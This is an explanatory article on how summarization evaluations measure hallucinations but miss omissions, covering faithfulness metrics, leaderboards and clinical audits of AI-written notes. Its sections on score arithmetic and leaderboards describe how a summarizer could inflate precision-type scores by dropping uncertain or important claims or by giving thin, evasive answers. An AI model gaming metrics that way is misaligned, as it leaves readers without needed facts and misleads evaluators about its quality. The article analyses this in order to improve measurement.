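# Omissions in summaries and why faithfulness evaluation undermeasures them

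## What counts as an omission in a summary?

Summaries are often written for people who will never read the original text. A summary can fail these readers by including something the original does not support, usually called a hallucination, or by leaving out something they needed, which is an omission. Language models now summarize medical records, meetings, news stories and scientific papers, and most automatic checks of these summaries look for unsupported statements. A summary can therefore pass the checks while leaving out the most important fact.

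In an invented example, an engineer inspects a footbridge and writes a long report. Eight facts in the report matter to the bridge's owner, including that a load-bearing cable has corroded. Three possible summaries follow, each with one fact per sentence. A summary's supported share is the fraction of its sentences that the report supports, and its key-fact share is the fraction of the eight facts that it includes.

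| Summary | Contents | Supported share | Key-fact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six true sentences, including the corrosion | 6/6 = 100% | 6/8 = 75% |
| B | Five true sentences, without the corrosion | 5/5 = 100% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| C | A's six sentences, plus a seventh with a wrong date | 6/7 = 86% | 6/8 = 75% |

B has the same supported share as A and a higher one than C. But an owner who reads B has no reason to close the bridge, whereas one who reads C knows about the cable despite getting one date wrong.

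The denominators explain the ranking. The supported share divides by what the summary contains, so an omitted fact doesn't affect it. This makes it a precision-type measure. The key-fact share is a recall-type measure because it divides by what the summary should have contained, which is eight key facts however short the summary is. But it doesn't penalize C's wrong date, so C ties with A. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024), a system for grading summaries, therefore reports both kinds of score, which it calls faithfulness and completeness.

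Counting facts isn't enough either, because a plain count gives every key fact equal weight. If the sentence about cable corrosion in A were replaced with one of the two key facts that A lacks, such as the date of the last repainting, the key-fact share would still be 6/8.

The engineer's report is the *source*, a term that also covers a conversation or a patient's record. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses *faithfulness* to mean that the source supports the facts in the summary. If the engineer named the wrong cable, a summary that repeats the mistake is still faithful, though inaccurate. The wrong date in C is a *commission error*, meaning content that the source contradicts or does not support. Song and colleagues define a *key fact* as a concise sentence that conveys a single piece of key information and involves at most two or three entities.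 *Coverage* is whether, or how far, a given piece of source content appears in the summary, and *salience* is how much that content deserves to be included. Many studies also use a *reference summary*, written by a person, as the standard for comparison. Checking all this by hand is slow, so evaluators often use an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to grade another model's output.

### Why translation is the easier case

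People who check translations can define an omission without mentioning importance, because a translation should carry over nearly everything. *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (2022), a paper on machine translation, defines an omission as content that is present in the source and missing from the translation.

Melamed's *Automatic Detection of Omissions in Translations* describes a method for finding omissions without knowledge of either language. The method needs only a list of matching positions in the two texts. It plots each pair of positions as a point on a graph, with the original on the horizontal axis and the translation on the vertical. The lengths of texts and their translations correlate at 0.991, so the points rise at an almost constant slope. Where the translator skipped a passage, the line is nearly flat, because the position in the original advances with little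 change in the translation. Melamed ran the method on excerpts from Canadian parliamentary records that other researchers had aligned by hand, and found omissions in the published translations, including one more than 450 characters long.

Translators sometimes shorten on purpose. In the same records, one translated "Why is the government doing this?" as "Pourquoi?" Deliberate cuts are rarely longer than a few words, but accidental ones are often a sentence or more, so Melamed could tell most of them apart by sorting the gaps by length.

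This approach doesn't work for summaries, which deliberately leave out most of the source text. *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2022) points out that a translated word usually has an identifiable counterpart in the original, whereas a good summary should drop much of a conversation. In QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts used in the paper, the average meeting runs to about 1,137 words and the average reference summary to about 71, so almost the whole meeting would look like an accidental omission on Melamed's graph.

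*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) compared 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital admissions with the summaries clinicians had written of those stays. It found that 63.5% of the sentences had no counterpart in the clinician's summary, 30.5% had an indirect one, and only 5.9% appeared there directly. These percentages are approximate, because a language model assigned the labels and agreed only moderately with clinicians who labelled a sample. Even so, a definition that counted every missing sentence as an error would fault practically every summary written by a competent doctor.

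Whether a missing fact is an error depends on what the summary is for, who will read it and how long it may be. Sparck Jones (1998) made this argument in *Automatic summarising*. She identified three parts to a summary's purpose: the situation where people will use it, the audience, and the use, such as deciding whether to read the source or replacing the source altogether. She argued that no summary can serve every purpose, and that it is "impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for". Some summaries are partial by design, such as one that gives only the plot of a novel.

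The footbridge report illustrates this. The owner needs to know about the cable, but a contractor quoting for repainting may need only the condition of the steelwork. A council's log of completed inspections may need only the date. Length also matters, independently of purpose. If the owner will read only one sentence, seven of the eight key facts must be left out, and B's real fault would be using that sentence to describe the handrails.

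Sparck Jones also sketched a test that avoids arguing about importance in the abstract. If librarians use summaries of book reviews to decide what to buy, one can check whether they make the same decisions from the summaries as they would from the full reviews. By that standard, the corroded cable belongs in the owner's summary, because leaving it out changes what the owner does. The test takes a lot of work, as she acknowledged, because it needs careful sampling and possibly a large study. It also suits summaries with one known use better than general-purpose summaries.

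### Two judgements in every claim of omission

A fact counts as an omission if it is salient and the summary does not cover it. Lin and colleagues assess these two conditions separately in their detector. They define the salience of a source sentence as the probability that a clinician would include its content in the summary, given the whole record. They label coverage 0 if the content is absent, 1 if the summary reflects it indirectly, and 2 if the summary states it. A sentence is a candidate omission if it ranks among the most salient and has a coverage label of 0.

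Separating salience from coverage helps because someone could defend summary B in two ways. They could argue that the cable did not belong in a summary of this kind, or that the sentence about "planned structural repairs", read properly, already includes it. The first argument is about salience, so settling it requires knowledge of the reader and the purpose, and people who know a field well often disagree about importance. Coverage can be checked using only the two texts, though this still takes judgement. When two clinicians independently labelled 300 sentences on Lin and colleagues' three-step scale, their agreement was 0.647 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

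The split also shows why omissions take more work to find than false statements. A reader can find false statements by checking each claim in the summary against the source, but to find omissions, they have to go through the source and decide what was important before checking whether the summary includes it.

A common shortcut is to treat the content of a reference summary as the important content. Zou and colleagues define an omission as content that appears in the reference summary but not in the summary under test. In one of their examples, two friends, Adam and Karen, discuss a third, May, who may be depressed. The reference summary includes their worry and Karen's plan to ask a psychologist friend for advice. A model's summary includes May's depression and Karen's plan to call a friend but leaves out Adam, the worry and the friend's profession, so all three count as omissions. This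 shortcut replaces a vague question with one that a program can answer, but it makes one writer's choices the definition of importance, so a fact that writer overlooked can never count as missing.

### Standalone facts, qualifiers and half-removed facts

Omissions also differ in what they do to the text that remains.

The simplest kind is a missing standalone fact, as when the report records a corroded cable and the summary doesn't mention it. Leaving the fact out doesn't change the meaning of the remaining sentences. Researchers mostly treat this kind as separate from unfaithfulness. *FABLES* (2024), a study of book-length summaries, classifies omissions as content selection errors and sorts them by what is missing: characters, events, details, relationships or themes. It suggests that content selection errors may be harder to detect than unfaithful claims.

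A missing qualifier does more to distort what is left. The engineer writes that the bridge is safe for pedestrians until April, and the summary reads "the bridge is safe". *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, gives a financial example in which a 12% rise in the use of digital advisory tools among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter becomes just a 12% rise. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this kind of broadening in 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the original texts did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The study also counted past-tense findings rewritten in the present tense and findings turned into recommendations, which are not strictly omissions. But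 the most frequent change was the loss of a quantity, as when a result about a stated share of patients became a result about patients in general.

A missing qualifier could count as an omission or as a false statement. Peters and Chin-Yee treat the broadened claim as unfaithful to the source. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) goes further and counts some summaries as unfaithful even though the source supports every word. It studies extractive systems, which build summaries by copying sentences or parts of sentences from the source. Human annotators found at least one problem in 30.3% of 1,600 such summaries. Only a few problems involved a claim the source didn't support, and most were pronouns or connecting words separated from the text they referred to. In 4.9% of the summaries, the choice of text misled in some other way. One of these could leave readers believing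 that a group of football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest.

Koupaee and colleagues prefer a third label, "ambiguous", for sentences that are faithful on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another. In one of their examples, the source article reports good evidence that medical cannabis helps with chronic pain and some other conditions, but little or none for depression, headaches and epilepsy. The summary mentions people who rely on the drug for medical reasons and adds that "there is limited or no convincing evidence that it works". Because the summary omits the conditions, whether the source supports this claim depends on which ones the reader has in mind.

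*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies news previews, the headline and image that people see on social media before they click through to a story. A preview misleads by omission if it would give readers a substantially different impression from the full article, even when the preview is factually correct. In the paper's data, the cause is usually missing background.

Given these disagreements, the sensible rule is to judge each sentence as it stands in the summary. If the source does not support the sentence, as with the 12% rise, it is a commission error even when a deletion caused it, and a good faithfulness check should catch it. If the source supports the sentence but readers still form a false belief because of what is missing, the error is an omission. Not all studies use this rule, so two studies can report different omission rates for the same summaries.

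The remaining case is a fact that is only partly removed, as when a summary drops the corrosion finding but still ends with "replace the north cable". An alert reader can infer that something is wrong with the cable, but not what or how badly. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) describes a summary that left out which foods a patient was avoiding but still said she was trying to follow a low-sodium diet. The automatic method being tested marked the fact as excluded, and the paper leaves open how to score the degree of exclusion.

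A fact missing from one part of a note often appears in another, at least in medicine, because clinical notes are repetitive. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found this when they tried to make test notes with known omissions. Of the 1,791 facts in their clean notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. When they tried to delete every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the rest failed because the fact survived somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. They ended up grading omissions by what remains: nothing, a fragment of the original statement or its immediate neighbour, or a full second mention, usually under another heading.

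Fox and colleagues count all three grades as omissions. Lin and colleagues' scale leaves a sentence off the list of candidates if it is covered even indirectly. A summary that drops the corrosion but keeps "replace the north cable" would therefore contain an omission by the first method and quite possibly none by the second.

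## Why do most faithfulness metrics not register missing content?

Most faithfulness metrics miss omissions because they score only what the summary contains, like the supported share in the footbridge example. They split the summary into pieces, check whether the source supports each piece, and combine the results into a score. Researchers designed the metrics this way because, around 2020, they worried most about summarizers making things up.

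### From word overlap to factual consistency

Before then, the standard measure was ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE can measure recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary) and precision (the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference). *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reported F1 scores, which combine the two, so a summary that left out half of the reference scored lower. But ROUGE compares words rather than facts, so it treats "the cable is corroded" and "the cable is not corroded" as a close match.

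That weakness became more serious once neural networks began writing summaries in their own words. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, cited studies that found factual inconsistencies in up to 30% of such summaries. In one of their examples, an article reports that police have arrested the mother of a quadriplegic man, and the summary calls the man by his mother's name. *Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2020) noted that ROUGE tracked how informative news summaries were, but that critics had found it a poor guide to factual consistency. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, described existing metrics as "largely insensitive to such errors".

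Researchers built metrics that measure only consistency. Kryściński and colleagues define a factually consistent summary as one that "contains only statements that are entailed by the source document", meaning statements that must be true if the source is. A summary of a long book can meet this definition with a single true sentence, and an empty summary meets it too.

### What each metric checks

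The first family uses entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another. Kryściński and colleagues' FactCC takes the whole source and one summary sentence, and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent. They made its training data by copying sentences from news articles and altering them. They labeled paraphrases consistent, and labeled a sentence inconsistent if they had swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added or removed a "not". They also dropped or repeated random words without changing the label, so that FactCC would tolerate clumsy writing. No training example was labeled inconsistent because it left out a fact.

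SummaC works one sentence at a time on both sides. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, split the source and the summary into sentences and used an entailment model to estimate how strongly each source sentence supports each summary sentence. Their worked example has four source sentences and three summary sentences:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
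|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest value in each column and averages them, which gives 0.67. The low value in the third column correctly marks a sentence that the source doesn't support. Source sentences 1 and 4 support almost nothing in the summary, which may mean that the summary has left out what they report. But their rows don't lower the score, and adding more rows like them wouldn't either. A second version uses all the values in a column instead of only the highest, but it also produces one number per summary sentence and averages them.

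The 2023 metric AlignScore follows much the same steps with larger pieces of the source. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) says that it cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), compares each summary sentence with every chunk, keeps the best match for each sentence and averages the results.

A second family of metrics relies on question answering. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a metric that picks noun phrases from the summary and uses one model to write a question that each phrase would answer. Another model then answers the questions from the source, and the metric averages how well its answers match the summary's. In the paper's example, the source reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." The summary reads "The Knicks beat the Bucks." When the question is "Who did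 the Knicks beat?", the answer from the source is the Rockets, which doesn't match the Bucks, so the metric detects the error. It generates no question about how the fans felt, because the summary doesn't mention them.

*QuestEval* (2021) is an exception because it also generates questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary, so a missing fact can lower the score. Fabbri and colleagues decided against this for their own metric because such questions may confuse consistency with relevance. A low score would no longer show whether the summary contained a false claim or omitted something.

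The third family breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed the method for biographies, which they checked against Wikipedia, but it works the same way for a summary and its source. The score of a text is

(number of its atomic facts that the source supports) ÷ (number of its atomic facts).

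A model's overall score is the average over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not affect it. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the same ratio and weights every fact equally.

Min and colleagues give the example of a generated biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision but omits a central event of her life. The biography says that she lost her place in the line of succession and was declared illegitimate. It also calls her queen, but it never explains how she got back into the succession.

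These metrics differ in how finely they divide the summary and how they search the source, but all except QuestEval only take content from the summary and check it against the source. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes FactCC, QAFactEval, AlignScore and FActScore as mainly assessing what a text contains, and says that an omitted fact leaves "no output span to verify".

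### What happens to the score when a claim disappears

Suppose a summary makes n claims, the source supports s of them, and the metric scores the summary as s/n. Deleting a supported claim changes the score to (s − 1)/(n − 1), a drop of (n − s)/(n(n − 1)). The numerator, n − s, is the number of unsupported claims, so if every claim is supported, the deletion doesn't change the score.

| Original summary | Deleted claim | New score |
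|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 claims supported (90%) | A supported claim | 8/9 = 88.9% |
| 9 of 10 claims supported (90%) | The unsupported claim | 9/9 = 100% |
| 10 of 10 claims supported (100%) | Any claim | 9/9 = 100% |

Removing the most important true fact therefore lowers the score by about one percentage point in the first case and not at all in the last. The summary in the last case could lose eight more claims and still score 100%.

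A summarizer often can't be certain that the metric will accept a claim. In a summary of n claims, let p be the chance that the metric accepts one particular claim, and q the average chance for the others. The expected score is q − (q − p)/n with that claim and q without it, so deleting the claim raises the expected score whenever p is below q. If nine claims each have a 98% chance and a tenth has a 70% chance, deleting the tenth raises the expected score from 95.2% to 98%. Repeatedly deleting the riskiest remaining claim never lowers the expected score, and eventually leaves only the claim most likely to be accepted.

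Real metrics behave roughly this way, although many return graded values instead of a yes or no. Laban and colleagues point out that removing the unsupported third sentence from their example would raise the score from 0.67 to 0.985. Removing the first sentence as well would, by the same arithmetic, raise it to 0.99, even though the source supports that sentence.

Short summaries have a larger advantage when a metric fails the whole summary for a single unsupported claim. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, a summary with five claims passes about 90% of the time and one with 20 claims about 67% of the time. Under this rule, deleting a claim never reduces the chance of passing.

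Min and colleagues' results suggest that these effects matter in practice. For every model whose biographies people checked, facts near the end were less accurate than facts near the beginning, so stopping early would have raised the score. Models that wrote very different amounts also got similar scores. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar factual precision, but GPT-4 gave about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT about 37. Vicuna and Alpaca, two openly released models, scored very close at the same size, although Vicuna gave about 51 facts and Alpaca about 17. Extra facts aren't always useful, but a reader who wanted a full biography would notice the difference.

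### Benchmarks without an omission category

Researchers test faithfulness metrics on collections of summaries with labelled errors, so the labels determine which faults a metric has to catch. For the FRANK benchmark, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected labels for 2,250 machine-written summaries. Annotators marked each sentence as factual or not, and sorted the errors into seven types:

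- the wrong action or relation
- the wrong person or thing
- the wrong circumstances, such as the date or place
- a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing or to nothing
- a wrong link between statements, such as a false order of events
- information from outside the article
- grammar so bad that the sentence has no clear meaning.

Only about 1% of the errors fell outside these types, and Pagnoni and colleagues concluded that the list was complete. It may be complete for errors inside a sentence, but they never asked annotators what the summary lacked, so the 1% figure doesn't account for omissions.

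*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) also has no category for missing content. It contains 889 pairs of summaries, each consisting of a reference summary and a version that a person edited slightly to introduce one error. Its seven categories cover wrong actions, entities, circumstances and references. In one part of the study, annotators could introduce any error they liked, and only five of 196 edits fell outside the categories. But the instructions asked for an unfaithful summary, and a summary with a true sentence removed is still faithful.

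Ma and colleagues also tested some older overlap measures, including ROUGE and BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context. They used the precision version of both, which suits a test of faithfulness but leaves out the part of ROUGE that could have registered missing content.

One benchmark counted omissions as errors for a time. Polytope, a dataset from 2020, labels summaries with eight types of error, including omission. Laban and colleagues added Polytope to their benchmark and counted a summary as inconsistent if it had any of five accuracy errors, one of which was omission. Fabbri and colleagues later relabeled summaries with omission and addition errors as consistent, because most of them copied their text from the source and said nothing false. This change follows from the definition of faithfulness. But a metric that gave those summaries low scores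 for missing content would now count as wrong, so anyone tuning a metric on the revised data has a reason to make it ignore omissions.

### How leaderboards treat short and evasive answers

Public leaderboards have moved from FactCC and other metrics from its time to newer detection models and LLM judges. Most of the scoring still evaluates what the response says. The organizers know that a model could score well by saying little, and have added some safeguards against this.

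Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection software, relaunched its leaderboard in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles. Each language model summarizes every article, and Vectara's detector scores each summary from 0 to 1. The main result is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5, which Vectara counts as hallucinations. If a model declines to summarize an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the percentage. To keep skipped articles from improving a model's result, Vectara also publishes an answer rate, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

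The answer rate accounts for refusals but not for thin summaries. Vectara's prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length and sets no minimum. The company publishes the average summary length as context but doesn't use it to calculate the hallucination rate. A single accurate sentence about the longest article in the collection, which has 32,000 tokens, would meet the length limit and count as an answer.

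FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, has a stronger guard against missing content. It contains 1,719 requests, each with a document, and covers question answering and rewriting as well as summarization. A response counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a model could score well under this rule with short responses that avoid the substance of the request. They therefore added a filter that rejects a response, even a correct one, if it "fails to properly address the user's request" (Google DeepMind, 2024).

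The filter targets extreme vagueness. For example, a user asks for the main reasons that a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response says only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. A response that gave three specific reasons but left out the largest would be much harder to catch, because the judges that apply the filter can't check the document for missing facts. Their prompt includes another response for comparison, but not the document. Jacovi and colleagues tried prompts with and without the document, and all three of their judges agreed better with human labels without it.

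The filter is also lenient by design, since it disqualifies a response only if all three judges find a major problem. In a test on 450 labelled responses, the most lenient judge, GPT-4o, appears to have caught only about 19% of those that should have failed. Because all three judges must agree, the filter can't catch more than GPT-4o does. On the leaderboard, the filter lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. Jacovi and colleagues say they wanted to remove the worst responses while keeping the focus on grounding.

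*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) updated the benchmark, replacing the old judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 but keeping the same requests and general approach. The benchmark was still in use in March 2026, when the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5.2 in first place with 76.17%.

The same suite includes a test that does measure missing content, although it uses questions about images instead of documents. For each question, people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked some as essential. An LLM judge then checks whether the response includes the essential facts and whether it contradicts anything known, and a response must pass both checks to count as accurate. The extra check changes the ranking:

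| Model | No contradiction | Essential facts covered | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 58.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% |

GPT-5 mini has the best no-contradiction score of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, but the two Gemini models rank first when coverage is also counted. The coverage threshold is low, at half of the essential facts, and the coverage check agreed with human raters somewhat less well than the contradiction check did. Even so, the results show that a precision-type score alone can rank a different model first than a score that also requires the important facts.

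### The case for measuring precision alone

A precision-type score has practical advantages. Whether a source supports a claim is a fairly well-defined question. When Min and colleagues gave a tenth of their biographies to two annotators each, the pairs agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on which model had written the text. The score doesn't require a list of important facts, so nobody has to decide what a particular reader needs. It is also cheap to automate. Min and colleagues estimated that human checks of 6,500 biographies would have cost $26,000, and their program needed no human annotators.

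FActScore measures precision but not recall, as its paper acknowledges, so a model may score higher by abstaining often or giving fewer facts. The paper recommends reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score, and leaves measuring recall to future work.

Evaluators who start from the source still have to decide what matters. Karkehabadi and colleagues propose a detector that changes one fact in the source and measures how much less likely the summary becomes. A large drop suggests that the summary includes the fact. But someone has to choose the fact first, and their method doesn't address how.

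This defence works well for a metric that people use alongside others, but it is weaker for a leaderboard whose main number readers may take as a guide to which model summarizes best. Vectara's answer rate and average length help, but they don't show whether a short summary kept the right facts.

In *Dont ignore omissions!*, a blog post from February 2026, the language generation researcher Ehud Reiter objects to the field's priorities more than to any particular metric. A search of papers from ACL 2025, a major language technology conference, found 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission". For EMNLP, another major conference, the counts were 64 and one. In a collection of papers that ran to early 2024, the ratio was only about five to one. Keyword counts probably exaggerate the neglect, since some researchers study the same problem under names such as completeness,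 coverage or recall, but differences in vocabulary are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Reiter argues that neglecting omissions matters most in medicine. If a patient tells a doctor they feel hot all the time and the summary leaves that out, the diagnosis could be wrong. The post also cites a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues tested language models' recommendations for 100 real medical cases. In 23% of the cases the models gave responses that could cause serious harm, and 76% of those were omissions. The study didn't test summaries, so its figures don't measure how often summaries fail. But they show that harmful responses can come mostly from what a model leaves out, which a check of its stated claims would miss.

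Reiter accepts that omissions are harder to detect than hallucinations, and suggests that this is partly why researchers neglect omissions, since many prefer problems they already understand fairly well.

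## How common are omissions compared with false or unsupported claims?

Most audits that counted both kinds of error found more omissions than false or unsupported statements, by margins ranging from almost nothing to about nine to one. One large census of medical notes found the opposite. Most of these counts come from medicine, where doctors checked AI-written summaries against patients' records and consultations.

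### What doctors found when they checked summaries

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest sentence-by-sentence check of AI-written medical notes. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations, 25 under each of 18 set-ups that varied the prompt or the processing steps. Fifty doctors checked the notes, two to each note. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant and the note lacked it. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

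The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). These percentages have different denominators, so although the omission rate is a little over twice the hallucination rate, that ratio doesn't show how much more common omissions are. Dividing both counts by the 450 notes gives about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations per note, a ratio of about nine to one.

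An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By this standard, 44% of the hallucinations were major, but only 16.7% of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is fair when comparing individual errors. But there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84), because omissions were much more common overall.

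The omission count also depended heavily on the set-up. In one series of structured notes, better instructions cut major omissions from 61 to zero over 25 consultations, while total hallucinations fell only from four to three. A set-up that extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note produced 47 major omissions, compared with 24 for a set-up without that step. The overall rates therefore average results from good and bad prompts. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts, so the company had an interest in showing that its revisions worked.

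Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found a much smaller gap in real records. They had two models summarize the doctor's note from each of 100 randomly sampled visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Two emergency medicine residents reviewed every summary.

| Share of summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
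|---|---|---|
| Omission | 50% | 47% |
| Hallucination (information absent from the note) | 64% | 42% |
| Inaccuracy (information the note contradicts) | 36% | 10% |

Hallucinations and inaccuracies are both commission errors. Some of GPT-4's summaries may have contained both, so the share with at least one commission error lies between 42% and 52%, which could be slightly below or slightly above the omission rate. With GPT-3.5, commission errors were clearly more common than omissions.

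Some of GPT-4's hallucinations arose because identifying details had been redacted from the notes. In 15 of the 48 hallucinations that the reviewers described, GPT-4 had filled in a redacted passage. This would happen less often with complete records.

An emergency physician then scored the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 to 7. Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42, whereas Asgari and colleagues found the opposite order. The worst error was a hallucination, in which the summary diagnosed a migraine patient with vertigo, probably due to a stroke. The next worst were two omissions. One summary left out that the hospital had activated its emergency stroke response, and the other left out an eye pressure measurement.

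Two further studies collected feedback from physicians who were using AI summaries at work. Kahl and colleagues (2026) analysed free-text comments by ten physicians on 147 summaries from a tool built into the electronic health record. The comments identified 46 omissions and five hallucinations, though 71 comments were positive. Stanford (2026) asked physicians in a ten-week pilot whether its AI-generated hospital summaries contained inaccuracies, hallucinations or omissions. For the 100 summaries that received feedback, the news site TechTarget reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Omissions were reported about twelve times as often as hallucinations, but not much more often than hallucinations and inaccuracies together. Such feedback includes only what busy physicians noticed, so it may undercount both types of error.

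### Do clinicians leave out less?

A model that omits a lot may still omit less than a person would. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) had seven primary-care doctors write 70 simulated patient records. GPT-4 and a doctor who hadn't written the record each summarized it in about 100 words. Three other doctors then rated both summaries without knowing who wrote which. They rated GPT-4's summaries better at avoiding important omissions, although they slightly preferred the doctors' summaries overall (7.39 out of 10, against 7.00).

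GPT-4 may have achieved this partly by being less selective. Raters agreed that a summary had no superfluous content in 91.9% of ratings of doctors' summaries, but in only 40.5% of ratings of GPT-4's. Despite the blinding, raters guessed the author correctly about 90% of the time, so their views of AI could have influenced the scores.

Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, also found fewer omissions in AI-written discharge summaries than in clinicians', using records for 401 newborns who had been in intensive care in India. This is weaker evidence, because the same model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote the AI summaries and scored both versions against a list of 72 fields. The team had also revised the prompts over 15 rounds to reduce omissions, while the clinicians wrote their summaries as part of normal care.

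In one of their 18 experiments, Asgari and colleagues found that clinician-written notes had fewer omissions than GPT-4's but slightly more hallucinations. It isn't clear whether clinicians or GPT-4 omit more in general, and the answer probably depends on the task and the prompt.

Clinicians' own notes seem to contain more omissions than false statements. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, which found an average of four omissions and one error per human-written consultation note. Notes by BART, an older language model, averaged 6.6 omissions and 3.9 errors. In their paper on LLM judges, Fox and colleagues compared 53 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found 1,030 discrepancies, of which 56% were missing facts. Some of the imbalance in AI summaries may therefore come from condensing a long source, which clinicians also have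 to do.

### Scribe audits and the effect of strict review

The highest omission shares come from audits of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compares three such audits with its own census. Biro and colleagues (2025) had residents read scripted consultations to two commercial products, and reviewers classified the 127 errors. Anderson and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated consultations to five products. Kernberg and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of using a scribe product.

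| Audit | Omissions, share of errors | Added or wrong content | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro, first product | 83% | 10% | 6% |
| Biro, second product | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Anderson | 76.3% | not separable | not separable |
| Kernberg | 86.3% | 13.7% | none |
| Fox and colleagues, census | 23.1% | 62.8% | 14.0% |

For the census, three commercial scribes processed the same 142 consultations, a mixture of recorded, simulated and specially written ones, and produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for one type of failure, and the twelfth was open-ended. The model proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute all of these, and a third model decided the cases where they disagreed. This left 618 errors, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one of them.

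In one of the surviving omissions, the note records a prescription but not the patient's answer about allergies. In another, a doctor tells a patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, and the note gives the resulting advice without any diagnosis. The commission errors include findings from physical examinations that couldn't have taken place, because the notes were of telephone consultations.

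The design of the census probably added to the commission errors. The scribes had no access to a patient record, so they sometimes invented a name, sex or date that a record would have supplied. These inventions account for 137 of the 618 findings. Without them, the omission share would be at most about 30%, still far below the share in the other audits.

Fox and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference to their review process, because the reviewing models rejected most of the omissions proposed to them:

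| Type of proposed error | Proposed | Survived review | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Missing fact | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |

The reviewers had instructions to reject any finding they could justify rejecting. It is hard to justify rejecting a finding about a wrong dose, because the transcript gives the right one, but a reviewer can nearly always argue that a missing fact didn't need to be in the note. If the reviewers had upheld findings of missing facts as often as findings of fabricated content, omissions would have been the largest class.

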